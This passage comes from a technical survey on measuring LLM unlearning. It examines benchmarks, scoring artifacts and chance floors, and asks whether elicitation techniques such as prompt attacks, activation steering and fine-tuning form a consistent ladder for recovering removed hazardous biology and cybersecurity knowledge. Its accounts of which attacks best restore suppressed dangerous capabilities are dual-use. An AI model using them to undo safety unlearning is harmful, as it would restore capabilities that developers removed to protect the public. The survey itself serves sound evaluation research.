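The BLUR benchmark (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) keeps the questions the same and varies the text used to train the unlearned model further. It uses three sets of text, graded as high, medium or low in relevance to the forgotten subject, and none is meant to contain the answers. For a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books, the sets are a text about Harry, a text about wizards and magic in general, and meaningless filler. Hu and colleagues assigned the grades by judgment, then measured how far training on each set moved the model's answers back towards those of the original model.

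Text that was more relevant recovered more of the unlearned knowledge in eight of nine combinations of subject and unlearning method. In the ninth, a model that had unlearned famous people with NPO recovered slightly more from text about car brands (0.259) than from text about films and celebrities (0.247). The paper's figures show that the filler lowered the score for RWKU's famous people with all three methods, although Hu and colleagues write that relearning improved the score for every data set and method.

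Even where the order held, knowledge may not be the only cause. On WMDP, gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that the perplexity of its answers (a measure of how unlikely a text is under the original model) was 229, compared with 1.5 before unlearning. Training such a model on almost any coherent text could help it write sentences again, and sentences share more words with the original answers than gibberish does.

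Two other papers report related orderings, though neither ordering concerns how strongly a probe draws out hidden knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts collateral damage into three levels and confirms the order with questions, on which accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. This result comes from one model and one method, and the last two levels are close together. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), the languages in which a model gained most from learning a fact were usually those in which it lost most from unlearning it, though the two quantities share a term that pushes them towards agreement.

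### Diagnosing separate skills

Cognitive diagnosis estimates which skills a pupil has mastered, which a single mark doesn't show. It uses a Q-matrix, a table that records with a 1 or a 0 whether each question requires each skill. A statistical model then estimates each pupil's mastery of each skill from their right and wrong answers. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to unlearning in a framework called UNCD, with language models as the pupils.

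Their benchmark tests a model's ability to assist cyberattacks in 14 domains from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The domains include reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), persistence (keeping access to a system) and collection (gathering data from the system). GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy questions, each on a single technique, and about 8,000 hard ones, which describe a scenario and involve 2.1 techniques on average. Seven doctoral students checked the questions.

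The two difficulty levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that places knowing and understanding below applying and analysing. As in RWKU, this order is an assumption. Lang and colleagues found that estimates of mastery from the hard questions were consistent with those from the full set. This supports the estimates but does not test whether the hard questions are harder, or stay harder after unlearning.

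Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and saved each model at four points along the way. This produced 64 partly or fully unlearned models, which they tested together with the two originals. Their main diagnosis model gives the chance that model *s* answers question *e* correctly as

P(correct) = σ( f( (θₛ − βₑ) ⊙ Qₑ ) )

Here θₛ lists the model's mastery of each concept, βₑ lists the question's difficulty on each concept, and Qₑ is the question's row in the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, so concepts that the question does not require have no effect. The function f, which a neural network learns from the answers, never falls as mastery rises. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability. If there is only one concept and f leaves its input unchanged, this is the Rasch model.

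Mastery averaged over all concepts adds little information beyond plain accuracy. The two correlated at 0.93 across the models, and at 0.96 with a second diagnosis model. Mastery of individual concepts is more informative, as these results for Llama-3-8B show. The original model's accuracy was 62.0%.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy afterwards | Change in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with training on retain data | 16.8% | Uneven fall; some mastery of collection survived |
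| NPO, with training on retain data | 50.1% | Fairly even fall, but reconnaissance largely survived |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original | 56.3% | Mainly a fall in resource development |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 57.4% | Falls in several concepts |

The last two methods resulted in almost the same accuracy but removed different things. In the first, accuracy fell by 45 points, but part of the target ability remained. A developer who looked only at total accuracy would miss both facts.

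The 16.8% score is well below the 25% or so that a model that had lost the knowledge would get by guessing among four options. This suggests that the model was avoiding correct answers, which takes some information about them, or that it favoured option letters that were seldom correct. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) makes the related point that a wrong choice does not show whether a model has lost the knowledge or has changed its ranking of the options.

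Large differences between concepts are unlikely to be sampling noise. The main diagnosis model used 5,000 questions, or about 350 per domain if spread evenly, which is enough to put the standard error of an ordinary accuracy score below three points. With that precision, a simple accuracy score for each domain would probably have revealed most of what the diagnosis model found, since each easy question tests one technique. Lang and colleagues also created synthetic pupils by resampling the models' answers, which gives the second diagnosis model more training data but no new evidence about how unlearned models differ. Their published confidence intervals also need some care, because one mean of 3.67 has an interval from 33.94 to 39.54, which excludes the mean itself.

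A follow-up experiment better supports treating the concepts as separate. Lang and colleagues chose one surviving concept in several of the models, wrote extra unlearning data about it, and unlearned again. For the Llama models, the concept was privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions on a system. Their mastery of it fell, and they lost a little general ability.

### Why a profile is not a depth score

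A depth score ranks all models on a single scale, but skill profiles can't always be ranked this way. If each of the 14 domains were either present or absent, there would be 16,384 possible profiles, whereas a perfect Guttman scale with 14 items allows only 15. Suppose one unlearned model still knows about reconnaissance but nothing about persistence, and another knows about persistence but nothing about reconnaissance. Neither has had more removed than the other. In cognitive diagnosis this is an ordinary result, but on a Guttman scale at least one of the two models would count as an error.

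Like an ordinary benchmark, UNCD varies the knowledge it tests but always asks plain multiple-choice questions. If a concept remains in the profile, a plain question can still elicit it, which is the shallowest result a ladder can give. The profile can't show whether a concept that disappears was removed or only suppressed.

UNCD's results are still a problem for a single depth score. If plain questions draw out a model's knowledge of reconnaissance but not of persistence, the removal was shallow for one and possibly deep for the other. The lowest rung that recovers knowledge from the model would then depend on which questions the tester asked.

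### Whether anyone has fitted a scale to a removal ladder

As of December 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv turn up no study that fits a Guttman or item response model to an elicitation ladder. The searches combined unlearning with item response theory, the Rasch model, Guttman scales or cognitive diagnosis, and could have missed work published only elsewhere. UNCD comes closest, because it estimates both ability and difficulty from the answers of unlearned models, but its items differ in subject, not in the strength of the elicitation technique. *PrivacyCD* (2025) also combines cognitive diagnosis with unlearning, but it does so to delete students' data from a diagnosis model.

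For ordinary language models, by contrast, researchers keep producing new item response models, and two of them bear on the difficulties above. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model by placing every language model and every question in a shared two-dimensional space. A language model does worse than its overall ability predicts on questions that lie far from it. This allows for questions that favour some models, as RWKU's blanks favour models that have learned to decline questions.

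*The Masked Advantage* (2026) assumes that a question translated into several languages is equally difficult in each, and it gives each model a separate ability for each language. Any effect of the language therefore counts as a difference in ability. But if a translation lowers every model's chances equally, treating the whole effect as a difference in difficulty would fit the answers just as well. The assumption may be harmless when comparing languages, but in a test of unlearned models, a similar assumption would count failures as lost knowledge even if the prompt was just harder.

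A shortage of language models would limit any such analysis. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that statistical models with extra parameters for discrimination and guessing predicted answers no better than the Rasch model, and suggested that too few language models had been tested to estimate those parameters. Collections of unlearned models are usually even smaller.

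The published averages are not enough for a scaling analysis, which requires data on which probes succeeded on the *same* fact. In Shah and colleagues' main test, models answered 20.1% of single-hop and 27.0% of two-hop questions after unlearning. Single-hop questions had become the harder item, so an ordering error is a fact that the model gives in reply to the single-hop question but not the two-hop one. If both kinds of question covered the same facts, anywhere from none to 20.1% of those facts could be ordering errors, compared with 14.7% if the two results were unrelated. H could therefore be as high as 1, a perfect scale, or as low as −0.37, which is worse than chance.

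## When a hard prompt is mistaken for lost knowledge

Graded probes are only as reliable as the scores at each level. A model can give a wrong answer because it has lost the fact, because unlearning has damaged its writing, or because it handles the question's format poorly. It can also give a right answer by guessing. Published tests of unlearned models contain examples of all these measurement errors, and some are as large as the effects of unlearning itself.

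### Answers in the wrong format

Most tests of hazardous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, which a tester can score in several ways, such as reading the letter the model writes or checking which of the four letters has the highest probability.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared these two scores for eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly before unlearning. RMU and ELM both reduced this to about 30%, but the answers the model gave after each method were quite different. ELM trains a model to write about the target subject as a novice would.

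| Method | Answers in the right format | Correct among those | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 40% | about 40% | about 30% |
| ELM | 90% | about 30% | about 30% |

Jang and colleagues scored each wrongly formatted answer as 25%, as if it were a guess, so RMU's total is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 31%. Marking those answers wrong would have given 16%, and leaving them out would have given 40%. The same model can therefore appear to do worse than guessing or clearly better, depending on how the tester scores wrongly formatted answers.

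The letter probabilities suggest that the unreadable answers do not hide more knowledge. These probabilities can be measured even when the model writes nonsense, and Jang and colleagues found that accuracy measured this way correlated strongly with accuracy in the written answers. If RMU's letter probabilities also give about 30%, the model must have been near chance on the questions it answered in the wrong format. The 40% would then come from a favourable selection of questions, those on which RMU had disturbed the model least.

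Longer answers make the problem worse. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* applied 12 methods to a version of Llama 3 8B and used a second model to judge whether each written answer implied the correct one. The original model's answers did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO, although the two resulting models scored almost the same on multiple choice (27% and 28%).

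At least part of that 2% reflects damage to the model's writing, so it isn't enough to show that NPO removed more knowledge than RMU. NPO pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, and the words it made most likely instead were garbled. RMU kept a pattern closer to the original model's and mainly changed the order of the options. NPO also left the model with a lower MMLU score, 46% compared with 60%.

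Scoring answers only as right or wrong loses this distinction. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) sorts them into correct recall, plausible but incorrect answers, and fabricated, unrelated or incoherent text. A plausible wrong answer at least shows that the model could follow the question and reply to it.

The scoring method can determine whether removal looks shallow or deep. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an unlearned model with an adversarial prompt. On the same biology questions, its accuracy was 53.9% when scored by letter probability but 26.3% when scored by its written answers. After retraining, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored by letter probability. They did not when scored by the probability of the answer's full text, especially if they had been unlearned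 with NPO.

Feng and colleagues also measured how often a short added text could draw out the correct answer, and how the methods compared depended on the task. When the model had to choose among four letters, RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to beat every other word in the model's vocabulary, both lowered it a great deal. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

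A lax scoring rule causes the opposite error. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, comparing a strict rule with one that accepts an answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. One NPO model's score rose from 0.67 under the strict rule to 0.90 under the lenient one because its answers listed several letters. The paper also suggests checking a rule by scoring the same answers against a letter known to be wrong. With no options in the prompt, the lenient rule gave the original model 0.87 for the correct letter and 0.84 for a wrong one, so the score was almost useless as a measure of knowledge.

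The type of question also affects how often models answer wrongly. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found more errors about forgotten claims on true/false and assertion–reason questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank ones. Guessing would tend to produce the reverse, since a guesser gets half of all true/false questions right. On claims the models should have kept, performance suffered most on fill-in-the-blank questions, so the order of the formats depended on which claims were tested. Wrong answers to assertion–reason questions can also have a cause other than a missing fact, because the models often judged both statements correctly but could not tell whether one explained the other.

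### What a model that knows nothing would score

Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%. A score near that would show complete forgetting only if every question tested hazardous knowledge and the options contained no clues to the answer, but researchers often treat it as complete forgetting anyway.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, examined a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them not dangerous. One asks which command changes the permissions of a file. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still be able to answer such questions. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the whole test before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score:

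(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 = 38.6 ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

Easley and Farquhar call the 58% conservative because the harmless questions tend to be more basic than the rest. If the model answered all 20 of those correctly, the floor would be 47 ÷ 128, or about 37%. Given the sample size, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 9% to 22%, which would put the first estimate of the floor between 28% and 32%.

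The choice of floor greatly affects how much knowledge seems to remain. Easley and Farquhar's own unlearning method left the model at 37%.

| Assumed floor | Points above the floor before unlearning | Points above it afterwards | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| 30% | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| 37% | 21 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers decided for themselves what counted as dangerous, and a high floor makes their method look better. But getting the score down to 25% would require removing harmless knowledge, such as how to change file permissions.

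The biology questions have a different weakness, which is that some can be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81%) correctly without seeing the question. The other 868 are harder to answer this way. If a model with no hazardous knowledge could also get the 405 right and guessed on the rest, it would get about 217 more right and score 49% overall. That is an upper limit, because the three models may have used real knowledge of biology to spot the option that sounded true. Still, a model that lacked this knowledge but kept its other abilities would probably score above the 25% expected from guessing.

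A score of 25% might therefore be a sign of too much damage to the model. Of the five methods tested in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, RMU gave Llama 3 8B the lowest cybersecurity score, 26.6%. The model's MMLU score also fell from 60.1% to 23.0%, which is below chance. RMU was the most successful method by cybersecurity score alone, but the model had lost nearly everything that a multiple-choice test can measure.

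The wording of multiple-choice options can give away the answer, even when the questions are about TOFU's invented authors, whom a model shouldn't know about before training on them. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B scored well above 63% on a multiple-choice version of TOFU without any such training. One question is about how a novelist uses her Chilean background. Five of its six options mention things like Japanese gardens or Russian folklore, and some even contain wording that marks them as inaccurate. Easley and Farquhar removed all such questions before testing.

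Feng and colleagues found a related fault in their own multiple-choice version of TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of the authors in the dataset, and its accuracy rose on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 could not have known anything about those people, so it must have learned what correct answers in the dataset tend to look like. In a series of graded probes that includes retraining, the same improvement would be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

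### Facts that resist unlearning

Even with a perfect scoring rule, the result would depend on which facts the tester chose. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, ranked 11,600 facts by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They trained models on all the facts and then unlearned either the rarest tenth or the most popular tenth. The table gives recall of the correct answer for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

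| Method | Rare facts, after unlearning them | Other facts | Popular facts, after unlearning them | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more collateral damage. The table only partly supports this. Gradient difference and RMU removed less of the popular facts, but gradient ascent and NPO removed more of them and did more damage to everything else. On a second model, Gemma 7B, all four methods removed a smaller proportion of the popular facts than of the rare ones.

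But popularity may not be the real cause. Before the extra training, Llama's recall was 0.54 for popular facts and 0.05 for rare ones, on slightly larger sets. It had learned many of the popular facts in pretraining, but the rare ones almost entirely in that short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning affects these two kinds of knowledge differently. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes a cleaner design, in which researchers train models from scratch on biographies and control how often each person appears.

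Another approach looks for the cause inside the model. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that carries a particular prediction. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, score each fact by comparing its circuit with one reference circuit from facts that are easy to unlearn and another from facts that are hard:

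difficulty = (1 − s_E) ÷ [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

Here s_E is the similarity to the easy reference circuit and s_H is the similarity to the hard one. A fact scores 0 if its circuit matches the easy reference and 1 if it matches the hard one. Easy facts relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, and hard facts relied more on connections near the output.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to build easier and harder forget sets from TOFU's fictional authors. They measured success on a scale where 100 means the model reproduces none of the correct words. Averaged over four methods, success was 57.8 on TOFU's standard forget set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard one. The gap between sets was sometimes larger than the gap between methods. On the standard set, NPO scored 54.0 and gradient difference 43.4, but NPO scored only 35.7 on the hard set, so testing the two methods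 on different facts could easily reverse their ranking.

The easy reference circuit came from facts that were easy to unlearn in trial runs, and the hard one from facts that were difficult to unlearn, so similar facts behaved the same way, as expected. More usefully, the difference carried over to other methods. Researchers still have no agreed way to match facts for difficulty. An alternative measure, based on how much a fact's probability changes when the weights shift slightly, had a correlation of −0.27 with the circuit score, meaning that facts rated harder by one measure tended to be rated slightly easier by the other.

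### Prompts that help one model and hinder another

A prompt that is hard for one model may be easier for another, so a tester cannot make the same allowance for every model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* gives clear evidence of this. In one experiment, the researchers put example questions and answers before each test question, both for hazardous biology questions and for 100 safe questions on neighbouring topics. The results below are for Zephyr-7B, with ranges where the examples came from different sources. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and OrthoGrad adjusts gradient ascent so that it interferes less with retained knowledge.

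| Method | Hazardous, plain | Hazardous, with examples | Safe, plain | Safe, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 64–65% | 98% | 99% |
| RMU | 32% | 24–29% | 47% | 25–26% |
| ELM | 27% | 40–56% | 28% | 77–93% |
| NPO | 25% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 27% | 67% | 25% |
| OrthoGrad | 31% | 27–29% | 36% | 25–26% |

The examples hardly affected the original model, but they raised ELM's score on the hazardous questions by 13 to 29 points and lowered SimNPO's by 19. Whether a question was harder with or without examples therefore depended on the model. With more than 1,200 questions, sampling error is under two points, so chance can't explain the difference between ELM and SimNPO.

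Such a reversal breaks the invariant item ordering that a ladder needs, in which the prompts keep the same order of difficulty at every level of residual knowledge. On a single scale of residual knowledge, the order could reverse only if the two prompts' curves, which plot success against residual knowledge, crossed. In this experiment, worked examples produced gains with only one method, although the large gains that Doshi and Stickland had reported might have suggested that such examples have a fixed place on a ladder. The gains also did not grow as the examples came closer to the forgotten subject.

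Rewording shows the same dependence, since Jang and colleagues found that it raised scores after some unlearning methods and not after others.

Across Zephyr and Llama 3 8B, the table gives 16 scores on the safe questions with examples for the four methods other than ELM, and 14 of these are exactly 25%. A model guessing at random on 100 questions would get exactly 25 right only about 9% of the time. Most likely, these models picked the same letter for every question, and each letter was the correct answer to 25 questions. If so, the prompt had stopped them from answering the questions, and their scores don't measure what they know. A tester using a ladder would still record these scores as failures on a stronger rung and count them as evidence of deep removal.

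### What a comparison model can correct

Comparing the tested model with either the original model or a retain model helps, and a little algebra shows how much.

Suppose a model's log-odds of answering a probe correctly are k − d − g, where k is its knowledge, d is the probe's difficulty for every model, and g is any extra difficulty the probe has for that particular model. Using the subscripts u for the unlearned model and o for the original, the difference between them on the same probe is:

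(k_u − k_o) − (g_u − g_o)

Comparing the two models cancels the general difficulty d, which a single score cannot separate from ability. A long or awkward question that lowers both models' log-odds equally will therefore not look like lost knowledge. The extra difficulty g remains, however. In the stress test, the examples lowered the original Zephyr's score by at most two points, so a correction based on the original would have been tiny. Almost all of SimNPO's 19-point fall would still have counted as missing knowledge, although the same model had answered many more of the plain questions correctly.

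Comparing with the original model also doesn't establish the floor. A retain model does this much better. It can guess, exploit carelessly written answer options, answer harmless questions and work things out from related facts, so its score reflects every source of correct answers other than the forget set. With a retain model for the cybersecurity questions, Easley and Farquhar would not have had to choose between floors of 30% and 37%. A score well below the retain model's would also reveal damage that a comparison with 25% would miss.

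*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for this standard and argues that tests of outputs alone can overestimate success. But it calls for comparing the two models' internal representations as well as their answers, which is a stricter requirement than matching scores.

The value of g can still differ between the two models, because a retain model writes normally and an unlearned model may not. Surviving knowledge raises the unlearned model's score and damage lowers it, so the two effects can cancel out. The RMU model that scored 31% was right on 40% of its readable answers and produced unusable text for the rest of the questions. An intact model that had never learned the subject could get the same score by spotting a few carelessly written answer options, but only the RMU model would have knowledge left to recover.

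Adding safe questions in the same format helps because they test for damage directly. If a model fails those too, its failure on the hazardous questions is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge is gone. But the safe questions can also make a model look more damaged than it is. After ELM, Zephyr answered only 28% of them correctly when asked without examples, which looks like severe collateral damage. It answered 77% correctly when the prompt included examples taken from the hazardous questions, so most of the safe knowledge was still in the model.

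## How different elicitation techniques relate to one another

A ladder requires rungs that measure one trait and keep a fixed order, and the rungs might not meet these requirements even if the score at each one is sound. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, because it applied one set of techniques to a large group of unlearned models.

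### A table of 65 models and 11 techniques

All 65 models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues made 64 of them by using eight methods to make the model unlearn hazardous biology and saving eight versions at even intervals during each run. Other researchers had released the remaining one.

Every version was tested with 11 elicitation techniques. Five change only the input, two alter the model's hidden states, and four alter its weights: pruning, further training on unrelated text, and two kinds of further training on biology papers. Each of the 715 cells in the resulting table shows a gain, which is the version's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after the technique minus its accuracy before.

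The accuracies below are for the best version of each method. RepNoise, RR and PB&J disrupt hidden states, as RMU does. LAT and TAR are forms of training meant to make unlearning harder to undo.

| Unlearning method | Before elicitation | Best input-based technique | Best technique that alters the model | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
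| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

The unlearning score rewards a method for lowering biology accuracy and penalises it for other damage:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

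RR lowered biology accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so it scores (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 = 0.96. TAR lowered biology accuracy almost as much, by 0.42, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so it scores only 0.09. Only TAR largely withstood further training, but the resulting model could barely write fluently.

### What three components capture

We can treat each version of the model as a point with 11 coordinates, one for its gain under each technique. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out (the first component), then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on until there are 11 components. If every technique's gain rose linearly with one underlying quantity, all the points would lie on a line and the first component would capture all the spread.

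Three components capture 89% of the variation in Che and colleagues' table, which they take as a sign that the techniques "exploit models via related mechanisms". In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) concludes more cautiously that the techniques do not seem to be doing completely different things.

The result is well beyond chance, since three components would capture only about 40% of the variation in a table of random numbers this size. It means that a tester who has tried a few varied techniques can predict a good deal about the rest. It is also the most encouraging evidence available that a ladder could be built.

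But a ladder needs one dimension, and the 89% figure doesn't show how close the data come to that. The first component could account for anywhere from 30% to 86% of the variation, and the first three would still total 89%. Across that range, Sha and Zhao's measure of effective dimensionality varies between about 1.3 and about 3.8. The make-up of the first component is another reason for doubt, since it mainly separates the two kinds of further training on biology from the other nine techniques.

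That split may partly reflect differences in how much each technique's gains vary. In the table above, input-based techniques added at most 14 points, while techniques that alter the model added up to 47. Che and colleagues subtracted each technique's average gain before the analysis, but they do not describe rescaling the gains to have equal spread. Without rescaling, the techniques with the most variable gains influence the components most. If the gains had a standard deviation of 12 points for two techniques and 3 points for the other nine, two components would capture 78% of the variation even if the gains from all 11 were unrelated.

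Component analysis also does not test for unidimensionality. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which analyses ordinary benchmark scores, points out that component analysis maximises the total variance explained and does not separate what the tasks share from what is specific to each. Factor analysis does separate them, and in that paper it gave much more reliable predictions for new models and tasks. Che and colleagues did not set out to test for a single trait, and they report neither a parallel analysis nor a check for correlation left over after one component.

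The component analysis was repeated on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, and three components captured 96% of the variance. Nine models can produce at most eight components, so three will always capture a large share, and the higher figure is not necessarily stronger evidence. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, had also concluded that the results were low-dimensional, using ten techniques.

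### Which techniques resemble each other

Across the 65 versions, the gains from any two input-based techniques had a correlation between 0.78 and 0.97. When one kind of prompt recovered the capability in a version, the others usually did too. Gains from techniques that alter the model correlated less strongly, both with each other and with gains from input-based techniques.

Che and colleagues also grouped the techniques by these correlations, and similar techniques mostly ended up together. Surprisingly, though, pruning and further training on unrelated text were grouped with some of the input-based techniques, and the two kinds of further training on biology resembled each other less than the input-based techniques resembled those that alter hidden states. It is therefore doubtful whether "retraining" should count as a single rung, since a version of the model that resists one kind may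 not resist the other.

The paper draws two conclusions from these data that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, the small number of components suggests that the techniques work through related mechanisms. In an appendix, the weaker correlations suggest that techniques that alter the model work through different mechanisms from input-based ones. Both can be partly true if there are two or three mechanisms, each shared by several techniques. That would help testers choose a small, varied set of techniques, but would make it harder to reduce the results to one number.

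A prediction exercise in the same paper also suggests that the techniques measure more than one trait. Che and colleagues used the gains from a few techniques to predict the largest gain that any other input-based technique would achieve on a version. They left out one unlearning method at a time and predicted the results for its versions from the rest. With four predictors, allowing techniques that alter the model improved the measure of fit from 0.77 to 0.83. If all the techniques measured one trait, the input-based ones should have been the best predictors of input-based gains, and replacing some of them with techniques less correlated with those gains should not have helped. The improvement is modest, though, and did not appear consistently when they predicted the average input-based gain instead of the largest.

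Even the high correlations among input-based techniques may reflect little more than a split between unlearning methods that prompts can partly undo and methods that they can't. Among the best versions of these methods, prompts recovered 7 to 14 points after ELM and the two forms of RMU, but only one or two points after the other five. That split alone would be enough to make all the input-based techniques correlate.

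### Why gains may move together

All gains for a given version are measured from the same score, its accuracy before elicitation. If two kinds of retraining each brought every version back to 65%, both gains would equal 65% minus that score. They would correlate perfectly, but they would reflect only how far unlearning had lowered the score, not how hard the knowledge was to reach. Most rows in the table come close to this, with accuracy returning to between 57% and 71%.

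The effect would occur even if no technique fully restored the capability. If the 11 scores after elicitation were unrelated to one another and to the score before, and all 12 varied equally, any two gains would still correlate at 0.5 because both are measured from the same starting score. Three components would then capture 64% of the variation in the gains.

The saved versions add to this problem because early ones have lost little, which leaves little for any technique to recover, while late ones have much more to regain. The first component could therefore partly reflect how far unlearning had progressed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a similar mistake with ordinary benchmarks, where factor models treat model size as if it were a capability. All 65 versions are the same size, but their stage of unlearning could be mistaken for a capability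 in the same way.

Che and colleagues reduced this problem by multiplying each version's row by the square root of its unlearning score. This makes a version's influence on the variance proportional to its score, so early versions have little effect. But the weighting also reduces the influence of heavily damaged versions. The best RR version has more than ten times the influence of the best TAR version, although TAR's pattern of recovery differs most from those of the other methods. The weighting makes sense for a developer, who would never release the TAR model, but it gives little weight to some of the most informative cases for a test of dimensionality. An unweighted analysis might need more components.

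The 65 versions are also not independent. Eight versions from one run resemble each other far more than eight from different methods would, so the data may provide little more evidence than eight separate cases. Che and colleagues warn that their p-values are useful only for "geometric intuition".

The 89% also depends on the choice of techniques, because it covers only those that worked on this model. Che and colleagues tried translated prompts and prompts with many worked examples, but left them out because they consistently failed. Graded probes typically include both techniques, and Doshi and Stickland had found worked examples very effective on other unlearned models.

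Finally, each cell is an average over more than a thousand questions, and averages tend to look more one-dimensional than separate answers, as Sha and Zhao found with MMLU-Pro. For example, two techniques could each raise a version's accuracy by 20 points while recovering entirely different facts.

### Whether stronger techniques dominate weaker ones

The evidence on the order of the techniques is better. For each of the 65 versions, Che and colleagues compared the more successful of the two kinds of further training on biology with the most successful of the five input-based techniques. Further training did at least as well on 64 of them. So whatever gain a tester chose as the threshold for success, there could be at most one version on which an input-based technique succeeded and further training failed.

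The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with its own input-based technique, which most of the research team could not see. Further training matched or beat this technique on 60 of 65 versions. That left five exceptions, compared with one for the best of five published techniques. If all five came from one unlearning method, the institute's technique would have beaten further training on most of that method's versions.

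Casper argues from these results that developers should use further training to test even models whose weights they never release. If it nearly always recovers more than prompts do, it gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover. That use needs only a strong top rung. (Some of what training "recovers" may be newly learned, which makes the estimate more cautious still but is a problem for measuring residual knowledge.)

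However, the comparison was an easy test for a ladder to pass. If a gain of ten points counts as success, an input-based technique succeeds on one of the eight methods' best versions, and a technique that alters the model succeeds on seven. A version would break the order if the first kind of technique succeeded on it and the second failed. If the two outcomes were unrelated, we would expect only 8 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 0.125 such versions, so finding none is hardly evidence of a ladder.

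The order fails even for the original model, on which the best input-based technique raised accuracy to 75% and the best technique that alters the model raised it only to 71%. Nothing had been removed from that model, so the five-point gain from the input-based technique must come from something other than recovering removed knowledge, such as better handling of the test. Five of the eight unlearned models gained less than five points from prompts.

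Even when the top rung recovers the most from every model, that doesn't establish how the rungs below it are ordered, or which model has had more removed. In the table, the best prompt brought RMU to 34% and RR to 28%, which makes RR look like the deeper removal. Techniques that alter the model brought RMU to 57% and RR to 66%, which makes RMU look deeper. With about 1,200 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so question sampling is unlikely to explain both gaps. If recovery depended on a single trait, and more of that trait never made any technique less successful, the model with more of it would score at least as high as the other in both columns, but neither model does.

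A "stronger" technique can mean one that takes more effort or one that recovers more of the capability. Che and colleagues found that techniques altering the model generally took less computation than the best automated searches for prompts. Ranking by effort would therefore put some retraining below some prompting, while ranking by recovery would put it above. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is complete. TAR's 36% might rise under a technique that nobody has yet tried on it.

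### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have repeated the component analysis on a second base model. Several have tested how some of the elicitation techniques relate, and their results are mostly evidence against ranking the techniques in a single order.

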